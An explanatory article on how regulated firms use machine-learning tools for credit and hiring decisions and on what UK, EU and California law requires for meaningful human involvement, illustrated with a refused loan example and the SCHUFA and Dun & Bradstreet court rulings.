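# Automation and human judgment in regulated firms' use of machine learning

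## What firms automate, and what regulators ask people to keep

Automated decision tools are software, often built with machine learning, that makes or shapes decisions about people, payments or trades. Banks use them to grade loan applications, insurers to sort claims, employers to rank job applicants and trading firms to place orders. Regulators and courts mostly accept this, but they ask for evidence that the firm understands the tool and that people still exercise judgment over its results. A firm can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

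### One refused loan

A self-employed decorator applies online for a £6,000 bank loan to replace her van. She and her figures are invented, but the steps are typical of consumer lending. The bank's software combines her form with her account history and a file from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The file shows a missed payment last spring. From this information, a model estimates a 12% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank lends only when that estimate is below 10%, so the software declines the application and sends her a refusal letter within a minute, without any member of staff having read any of the information.

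People could have stepped in at several points. Before she applied, staff could have chosen different data, a different model or a line other than 10%. When her data came in, someone could have checked the missed payment, which came from a phone bill she had successfully disputed. Between the score and the letter, the bank could have passed her file to a reviewer, the person who examines a tool's output and may accept or change it. If the reviewer had granted the loan despite the tool's output, that decision would have been an override. After she received the letter, she could have asked for a person to look at her application again. At the end of the year, an analyst reading the refusals might have noticed how many went to self-employed applicants with one bad season.

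Of these people, only the reviewer who sees the file before the letter goes out could have kept the decision from being solely automated. In UK and EU data protection law, a solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses that definition in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Meaningful human involvement means that a person with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. The ICO contrasts this with a token gesture or rubber-stamping, which here means approving outputs without considering them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review after the letter has gone out human intervention, a remedy for a decision that software has already made alone.

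*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the decorator, the 12% is the prediction, "decline" is the recommendation, the bank's adoption of it is the decision and the letter is the execution. Because nobody intervened between the recommendation and the decision, the two were in practice a single event.

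### From past cases to a score

Machine learning finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives credit scoring with decision trees as an example. Suppose a bank has records of 200,000 old loans, each showing what it knew at the time and whether the borrower repaid. The training software searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not, such as whether the person had missed a payment in the past year. It then splits each group with another question, and repeats this until the groups are small. A new applicant's answers place her in one of these groups, and her score is the share of past borrowers in that group who defaulted.

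A single decision tree is easy to read, but its predictions are crude. Lenders can usually predict more accurately by combining hundreds of trees, for instance by building each new tree to correct the earlier ones' errors and adding up all their outputs.

The model scores each applicant, but the bank sets the threshold that determines who is refused. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a failed one loses it L, lending to someone whose chance of default is p has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L). A bank that earns £500 on a good loan and loses £4,500 on a bad one breaks even at 500/5,000, or 10%. If it earned £700 on a good loan, the threshold would rise to about 13.5%, and the decorator would get the loan for her van with the same data, model and score. Setting the threshold is therefore also a human judgment, which the bank makes once for thousands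 of people.

A firm can know that such a model works without knowing why it gave a particular answer. The bank tests the model on old loans that it kept out of the training data. If about 12 in 100 of the borrowers scored at 12% defaulted, and the scores hold up equally well at other levels, the bank has good grounds to rely on them across its lending. This test doesn't explain why the decorator scored 12%. Her score is a sum over hundreds of trees, and the effect of a missed payment may be large if her income is irregular but small if it is steady. Other software can only estimate how much each item contributed, and different methods can divide up the same score differently.

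The test also concerns groups. Of 100 applicants who score 12%, about 88 would have repaid. Refusing all 100 is still right by the bank's arithmetic, but the ICO warns that what holds for most of a population may not hold for one person in it. The bank also will not find out which 88 would have repaid, because it sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. Its records therefore show bad loans but not mistaken refusals.

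### What automation gains, and what people can add

Automating decisions benefits firms in several ways. The ICO lists four: quicker decisions where there is a lot of information to analyse, less variation between decision-makers, criteria that a firm can audit and improve, and letting small firms handle a large volume of business. Once a model exists, scoring one more application also costs almost nothing.

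A model may also choose loans better than people do. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) compared a machine-learning model with the human investors on a peer-to-peer lending site, where individuals fund loans to strangers. Each side's predictions of default determined a portfolio of loans, and the model's portfolio earned more at every loan amount. This is decent evidence that a model can outperform a crowd of investors, but weaker evidence that it can outperform trained loan officers. The comparison also covered only loans with known outcomes, so it too can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

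Consistency can also spread errors. An out-of-date data feed can affect everyone the tool scores that week, whereas a tired loan officer who misreads a file harms one applicant.

Regulated firms have found the balance attractive. The most recent official count for finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Four in five of those had deployed AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little or no approval between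 steps, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

The 86% probably overstates how common AI is across the whole sector. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites a general business survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. That survey is older and covers a different mix of firms, and across the economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Using AI also covers much more than letting it make decisions. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the systems in the 2026 survey, the largest share of any area. In the 2024 round, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Globally, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 75% of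 industry respondents used classical machine learning, and Digital Today lists fraud detection, credit screening and anti-money-laundering checks among its uses.

The usual view is that people should contribute context that the data lack and a willingness to make exceptions. *Explainable Automated Machine Learning for Credit Decisions* (2024) says that people are crucial for ambiguous cases, unusual circumstances and ethical choices, but only as a premise in its introduction. The decorator's case shows why the premise is plausible, because nothing in her credit file distinguished the disputed phone bill from an ordinary missed payment.

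In commercial lending, people have long made the final decision. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a process in which a scorecard assigns a company a preliminary risk rating. A manager then weighs everything known about the company, including qualitative matters such as how well it is run, and sets the final rating, sometimes several notches away. A model trained to predict the managers' final ratings got more than 95% of them right, but that doesn't show that software could replace the managers. Somebody has to judge how well a company is run before a model can use that judgment, and if managers seldom change the preliminary rating, a model can score well just by repeating it. Matching the managers' ratings also doesn't show that the model is right about the borrowers.

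Keeping people involved is also supposed to ensure that someone is answerable for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight built around a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings, not responsibility itself, but the result suggests that a firm cannot make someone answerable just by putting their name on a form. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and argue that the firm stays accountable whatever the reviewer approved. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who absorbs the blame for a system without the authority or information to prevent its failures.

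### Three places for judgment

Human oversight is the wider set of ways people watch, limit, correct or stop a tool, whether or not they see each case. Within it, people can exercise judgment in three places.

A firm can have a person approve every output before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. It gives the most control over individual cases but is the slowest option, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes decisions such as diagnosis or large loans. It goes wrong when volume rises. In their example, a reviewer at a lender gets some three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows about a minute and a half for each. Under such pressure reviewers tend to rubber-stamp proposals, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes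 this worse.

Reviewing only selected cases is cheaper. The bank might let the software approve every applicant below 8%, refuse every applicant above 15%, and send the rest to staff. A staff member would then read the decorator's application. But the selection rule determines which mistakes staff can catch. A rule that selects cases close to the threshold finds the doubtful ones but misses confident mistakes, such as when the model scores an applicant at 40% because the credit file contains a stranger's debts. Where staff watch a stream of alerts instead, Darapaneni and colleagues point to fading vigilance and alert fatigue.

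Choosing which decisions to review also affects which ones count as solely automated. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the ICO's draft, notes that human involvement has to be meaningful each time a firm makes a decision about a person, and that occasional spot checks leave some decisions unchecked. If a bank reviews a tenth of its refusals, the review may be useful, but the other nine-tenths remain solely automated.

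The third option is to supervise the system as a whole. People set its objectives and its threshold, study its results in aggregate, and change it or switch it off. Only someone at this level is likely to notice that the tool refuses too many self-employed applicants, since a reviewer who reads one file at a time sees only individual cases. But by the time the pattern is visible, the firm has already sent the refusal letters. A firm can also supervise the system well and still have no meaningful human involvement in any single case. Many firms will want all three options, with individual approval kept for the largest or most sensitive decisions.

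### Proving understanding and proving judgment

A firm must produce evidence about the model to show that it understands a tool. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Firms address it through validation, a critical check of whether a model works as intended and where it fails, and through effective challenge, which is criticism of the model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. The firm also needs evidence about individual cases to show that people exercise judgment. In the decorator's case, this would cover who looked at the file, when, what information they had, and whether they could have said yes. Burges Salmon reports that the ICO's draft stresses clear records of how and when people were involved.

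Two imaginary banks show that understanding a model is separate from exercising judgment over individual refusals. One has tested its model thoroughly, knows which groups it serves badly and can tell the decorator which items weighed most against her, but nobody reads its refusals before they go out. The other buys its scores from a supplier that will not disclose how they work, and employs experienced officers who read every file and often override the scores. These officers sometimes lack information they need. An officer may learn that the decorator's income dropped because she broke her wrist, and want to allow for it. But the officer does not know how heavily the score already counted the drop, if at all, and so cannot tell how large the allowance should be.

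Firms like the second bank seem to be common. Tech Monitor reported that in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding, and that understanding was worse for systems from outside suppliers. Firms have since come to depend more on those suppliers. DIGIT reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The ICO (2026) also cites evidence, in a draft impact assessment published with its guidance, that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

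*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) helps explain why work on one proof does so little for the other. It sets four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge of when and how to use that power, enough self-control to act on it, and the intention to reduce the risk. Validation can supply part of the knowledge, but it doesn't give reviewers power or make them want to use the power they have.

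The two proofs overlap in what the reviewer must know. The ICO's draft, as the law firm Slaughter and May quotes it, calls for the person involved to be trained and qualified to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". That is working knowledge, much less than a validator needs. One sentence on how the score treats a temporary fall in income would have helped the officer at the second bank a good deal.

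A written AI policy does not show that a firm monitors its systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Some of that gap may exist because firms are unsure how much monitoring or review is enough. According to the UK government plan published in July 2026, firms were still asking regulators how their general principles on explainability and accountability apply to particular uses of AI.

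## UK employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report of 31 March 2026, compares what employers believed about human involvement in recruitment with what their staff did. It draws on evidence from over 30 employers who talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

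The ICO relied on what these employers chose to share and did not audit them. It named none of them and gave no figure for how many had misjudged their own process. The ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same report, covers procedures, not outcomes, so it can't show whether any employer turned away people it should have hired. Still, employers who volunteer to show a regulator how they hire are probably more confident about it than most, and practice elsewhere may well be worse. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

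### What the tools did

Employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract very many applicants, and for graduate or early-career jobs whose applicants have little to put on a CV. They used them early in hiring, before a candidate met anyone. Some tools scored CVs and written applications. Others scored candidates on behavioural games or psychometric tests, marked their interview answers, or assessed the language and tone of their speech on video to predict their personality type. The ICO saw no use of biometric data, for example by software that detects emotions in video interviews.

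One company in the report gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of the personality traits the company wants. The company believes this is a fair way to judge people who have no relevant experience.

Employers told the ICO that automation shortened the time to hire, that candidates were more engaged and did better in the final stages, and that new staff stayed longer. The ICO gives no numbers for these claims. Faster hiring is easy to believe, but confirming the other two gains would require a comparison with people hired the old way, or ideally with low scorers whom the employer hired anyway, and the ICO describes no such comparison.

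### Where the decision happened

A case study of a traffic-light tool shows how an employer can mistake an automated decision for a human one. Each candidate answers a series of questions in software, which then labels the candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every label and answer, and she is trained to review all the scores. In practice she starts with the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. She formally rejects each red candidate herself, but she isn't looking for anything that might change the result, so the decision is in effect made when the software assigns the label. The ICO classes these rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. A green candidate in the same round, whose answers she weighs, does get a human decision.

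The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives a longer example that covers a whole hiring round. The hiring manager sets the personality types, behaviours or skills she wants. Candidates take a test, the software turns each performance into a "fit" score, and anyone below the pass mark gets a scripted rejection email. Those rejections are solely automated. The software then ranks everyone who passed, and managers invite the highest scorers to interview and reject the others without considering every application. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated too, although a person carried them out. A person decides only at the last step, when a manager meets the interviewees and chooses among them.

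Some automatic rejections fall outside the rules. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who answers no. The ICO says the software makes no decision here, because a person set the criterion in advance and the software evaluates nothing. A person also sets a pass mark in advance, but it applies to a score the software produces by evaluating the candidate. The ICO's examples don't cover cases in between, which could be hard to classify, such as an employer that awards points for a dozen yes-or-no answers and rejects anyone with fewer than eight.

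Hiring managers and psychologists also help to design these tools by choosing the traits and configuring the models that produce the scores. The ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement, since the design work ends long before anyone applies and can't alter a particular applicant's result.

An employer can use a similar tool and pass the test. In another of the ICO's examples, software ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can consult the candidates' CVs, and decides whether each candidate progresses.

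### From a near-ban to permission with safeguards

Until February 2026, an employer that wrongly thought a person was deciding risked breaking Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if the person affected had given explicit consent, the decision was necessary for a contract, or the law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which let firms make most such decisions if they provide safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

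An example in the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance that predates the new rules, shows how much the law has changed. An IT company gives applicants for a developer job a multiple-choice aptitude test, which software marks. The company then uses the scores to eliminate half of them, and nobody considers their overall performance. Under the draft, this is unlawful unless the company can rely on one of the exceptions. Under the new articles, the company could usually do this if it offered the safeguards.

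The rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement. Hiring qualifies easily: the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives online recruitment without such involvement as an example of a similarly significant effect. The firm must then provide four safeguards, which the ICO covers one by one in its draft guidance:

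- information about the decisions it has made about the person
- a way for the person to make representations
- a way to obtain human intervention
- a way to contest the decision

Tighter conditions still apply when a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The firm then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. These conditions could easily apply to an employer whose tool takes in answers about a disability.

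All the ICO's evidence from employers dates from before the law changed. If the ICO is right about what they were doing, some of them were making solely automated decisions while the near-ban still applied, and would have needed one of the three exceptions. The ICO does not pursue this, and in its initial contacts it did not specifically ask employers which exception they relied on, to avoid confusion while the law was changing.

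Because the employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, they had not given candidates the required safeguards. Their privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to a supplier's policy. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. According to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, the ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it believed were automating recruitment decisions, and they have since committed to improving their practices.

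### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22A now contains the phrase "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO adds that firms must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the software's evaluation of someone's personal characteristics), because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile.

The ICO's draft guidance gives five criteria for "meaningful" human involvement. The person involved should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, be suitably trained, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. For recruitment, the ICO adds that reviewers should not give the tool's recommendation disproportionate weight, and that a person should choose whom to interview when several candidates have similar qualifications and experience.

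Most of these criteria describe the reviewer's position, which a firm can document with job descriptions and training records. The manager with the traffic-light tool probably met those criteria. She had access to the answers, some training and the authority to say yes, but she did not use them on the red candidates. She failed the criterion that is hardest to prove, which is taking the relevant data into account. The ICO's five criteria set no minimum time per case. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system, but the example does not describe what the review involved.

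The older recruitment draft more practically suggests recording every time a reviewer overrides the tool. If the log showed thousands of rejections and no overrides, the employer would have to argue that the tool was almost never wrong, or admit that nobody was really checking. Even a recruiter who reads every file may be prone to automation bias, which researchers have tested in experiments.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. Its *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026). The details may change, but the core of the test probably won't, since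 the ICO already required more than a token gesture under the old Article 22. In the EU, data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### A recruiter who reads only the shortlist

California has put a similar test into binding regulations, the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other information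 relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Both tests therefore cover competence, information and authority. The ICO requires more knowledge, since its reviewer should understand the system's limitations and risks as well as its output. It also states explicitly that the review must come before the decision takes effect and must cover every person, which California's definition only implies.

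Suppose a recruiter has 400 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and she reads the top 40 CVs carefully, picks eight people to interview, and rejects the bottom 360 without opening their files. In the UK, a human made the decisions about the 40 people whose CVs she weighed, whether or not they got an interview, but the decisions about the other 360 were solely automated. The ICO's fit-score example is almost the same and leaves little doubt about this.

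She compared the eight people she chose to interview with only 32 others. The software's ranking ruled out the rest, so she would not have considered a strong candidate placed 200th. Her employer could reply that she made a single decision about whom to interview, and that choosing eight people necessarily meant turning down everyone else. That would be a good argument if she had compared the eight with all the other applicants.

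California's rules probably lead to the same result. They treat the denial of an employment opportunity as a significant decision, and the recruiter did not review the CVs of the 360, which are plainly relevant information. But the employer has a little more room to argue, because the definition refers to "the decision" without saying whether a batch of 400 applications involves one decision or 400, and a recruiter who had studied the whole ranking could say she had analysed the output. This seems the weaker reading, though the text does not rule it out as clearly as the ICO's draft does.

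Neither test gives applicants a right to have someone read their CV. If the recruiter had used no software and read only the first 40 applications to arrive, the other 360 applicants would have been treated at least as arbitrarily, but the rules on automated decisions would not apply.

### The cost of reading every application

An employer can read 400 CVs but may not be able to read 10,000, and avoiding that work is a large part of why employers buy these tools. The ICO says that automated recruitment tools exist to reduce human labour, and it found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable in rejections. Its older recruitment draft describes a graduate scheme so popular that the employer can't practically sift applications without automation.

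The company with 10,000 applications would need about 830 hours, or around five months of one person's working time, to read them all at five minutes each. At £35 an hour, the ICO's estimate of what a manager's time costs, that is about £29,000 a year. The company might consider this reasonable for filling 100 jobs, but it would lose much of the saving the tool was supposed to bring. Five minutes may also be too little to weigh a personality profile against a CV.

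The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, does not estimate the cost of changing a hiring process or reviewing applications. Its main costing is for reading the guidance, which is 14,184 words long. At 75 words a minute, this would take a manager three hours and ten minutes and cost £111. The ICO calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation would need to read the guidance. It attributes most of the cost of compliance to the legislation.

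A table in the assessment lists a saving of £4.7 million a year in legal advice as a benefit of the guidance to firms that automate decisions, but according to a footnote, the saving comes from the Act, not the guidance. If each of the 44,000 businesses that the ICO estimates make automated decisions read the guidance once, the cost would be about £4.9 million.

The figure of 44,000 is probably too low. It is based on a 2024 government survey in which 1% of businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. In its assessment, the ICO says the share is low partly because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in *Recruitment rewired* would have said their own systems did so, and the ICO disagreed with many of them.

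An employer that can't read every application can now automate openly. Employers must either apply the safeguards or ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, and the ICO leaves that choice to them. The ICO already tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it. The recruiter with 400 CVs could probably keep her routine if her employer treated the 360 unread rejections as solely automated and told those applicants how to challenge them. But the ICO also says that employers who include meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. It isn't obvious how a mixed process would meet that requirement, and the final guidance ought to settle this.

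Open automation is likely to be much cheaper. If the company's tool rejected 8,000 of its 10,000 applicants and one in twenty of those rejected asked for a human review, 400 reviews of 20 minutes each would take about 130 hours and cost under £5,000. But most of the saving would come from the 7,600 people who did not ask for a review, some of whom may have been rejected by mistake.

The older ICO recruitment draft gives the example of a financial firm that gets 20,000 applications and buys software that is 99.9% accurate at removing people who do not meet its minimum criteria. The ICO estimates that the software would wrongly reject 20 suitable candidates, and relies on them to appeal. That could work, because applicants who know the criteria can tell that they met them. But an applicant whom a personality test has scored as insufficiently adaptable has no comparable way to know that the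 score is wrong. An employer that uses such scores would do well to review a random sample of its rejections as well as hearing appeals, because sampling could find mistakes that candidates could not report.

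## Credit scores that already amount to a decision

The employers who spoke to the ICO used tools to sort their own applicants, but in consumer lending, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, so each can say that the other decided. The EU's highest court considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency.

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which largely bans solely automated decisions. The three exceptions are for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the UK has replaced it. When a firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

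### Why SCHUFA's score counted as a decision

The dispute behind the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score itself.

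SCHUFA's argument is somewhat persuasive. A credit agency doesn't lend money or set the threshold, and a bank is free to lend to someone with a poor score. In the decorator's case, the 12% prediction would be the equivalent of SCHUFA's score, and the bank made its decision later.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the parties agreed that it was a form of profiling. The significant effect came from what banks did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, the Court of Justice held that calculating it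 was already a decision.

The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection when two companies are involved. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. She might have demanded it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it.

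Under the ruling, an agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores may still produce them, but only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German data protection law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates how firms use a score but not how an agency produces one. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision could authorise the scoring.

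### How much weight other evidence needs

The court set no percentage for how often a loan officer must depart from the score. It referred to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score and to a score with a "determining role". A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another. SCHUFA could ask lenders to promise an independent review, but the promise would not help much if they still refused nearly everyone with a low score.

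Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with scores below the level it normally accepts. Its loan officers read every file. They lend to 4 of the 200 low scorers and turn down 150 of the other 800 because of something else in the file. The score probably plays a determining role for the low scorers, because the officers refuse 98% of them. This is so even though the officers depart from the score in 154 of the 1,000 cases, a seemingly healthy override rate of about 15%. If they had lent to 60 of the low scorers, the refusal rate would have been 70%, which is hard to describe as almost all cases. The court has not said what refusal rate between 70% and 98% would be high enough.

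A high refusal rate does not prove that officers defer to the score. Low scores often reflect missed payments and heavy debts, so a careful officer who never saw the score might refuse most of the same people. The court did not have to decide between these explanations, because the question from Wiesbaden was premised on the lender drawing strongly on the score.

A bank could test how much the score influences its officers by removing it from a random sample of low-scoring files before they decide. If the officers refused 70% of those applicants without the score and 98% with it, the score would explain much of why refusals are so uniform. If they refused 95% without it, the bank could argue that its officers were reaching their own conclusions. Pairs of applicants with the same score and different outcomes would also be useful evidence, provided the officers had recorded their reasons.

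This test differs from the ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement, which mostly concern the reviewer's position and the review itself. An officer with enough time, information and authority might meet those criteria and still refuse nearly every low scorer. In the EU, the bank could then say that a person had made its decision, but the agency's score might still be a separate automated decision about the same applicant. To avoid that result, officers probably have to do more than look at other evidence. The evidence has to lead them to approve low scorers often enough to show in the bank's figures.

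### Later rulings and a proposed amendment

Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to scores used outside bank lending. Austria's data protection authority ruled on 25 September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny consumers an energy supplier's services, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The authority immediately restricted the processing and ordered KSV1870 and the energy supplier to disclose more information.

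IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court in Germany awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose SCHUFA score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance. It says the court prohibited automated SCHUFA scores whenever they harm someone's legal position. Taken literally, this would leave no room for the exceptions in Article 22, so the ruling may be narrower than the report suggests.

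Lawmakers may still change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to reduce businesses' compliance costs, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi thought the proposed change to the article would weaken it. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change.

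The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed over 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. For now, lenders have to follow Article 22 as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

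### What a firm must tell a refused customer

The right to contest an automated refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found that her finances were not good enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

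In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had given CK no further information. She challenged the city's decision in another court, which appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert said the company should give her the personal data it had used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also provide a list of scores produced by the same calculation over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

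The Court of Justice put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so that she could give her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it.

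The court suggested that an adequate explanation might, for example, tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the Austrian court confirmed that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

The company had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An authority or court can therefore examine a formula that the customer never sees, though the customer should still get an explanation she can use.

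The court based this right on a provision about automated decisions under Article 22, so a lender whose officers really decide each case may owe the applicant less explanation than a lender that automates everything. Applicants still have the right to see their personal data, but a list of data does not show how the lender used it.

Regulators have fined firms for failing to explain automated refusals. The largest recent German example is in HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report from Hamburg's data protection authority, which fined an unnamed financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company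 accepted the penalty. The fine made up nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines the authority had imposed so far that year.

The Hamburg authority did not say why the software rejected people with good credit. The software may have applied a legitimate criterion that had little to do with their credit, or it may have used bad data. Without an explanation, the customers couldn't tell which. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure to explain an automated credit card refusal, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports.

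### One refusal, several reasons

Even a lender that wants to explain a refusal must choose how to derive the reasons from its model. Suppose the bank that refused the self-employed decorator used only four inputs: her income pattern, whether she had missed a payment, the size of the loan and the age of her account.

An applicant with a steady income, no missed payment, a loan of £5,000 or less and an account at least three years old gets a score of 4%. The model adds 1.5 percentage points for irregular income, 0.5 for a missed payment, 2.5 for a larger loan and 0.5 for a newer account. It adds 3 more for the combination of irregular income and a missed payment, because past borrowers with that combination defaulted much more often. All five additions apply to the decorator, so her score is 12%, and the bank lends only to applicants who score below 10%.

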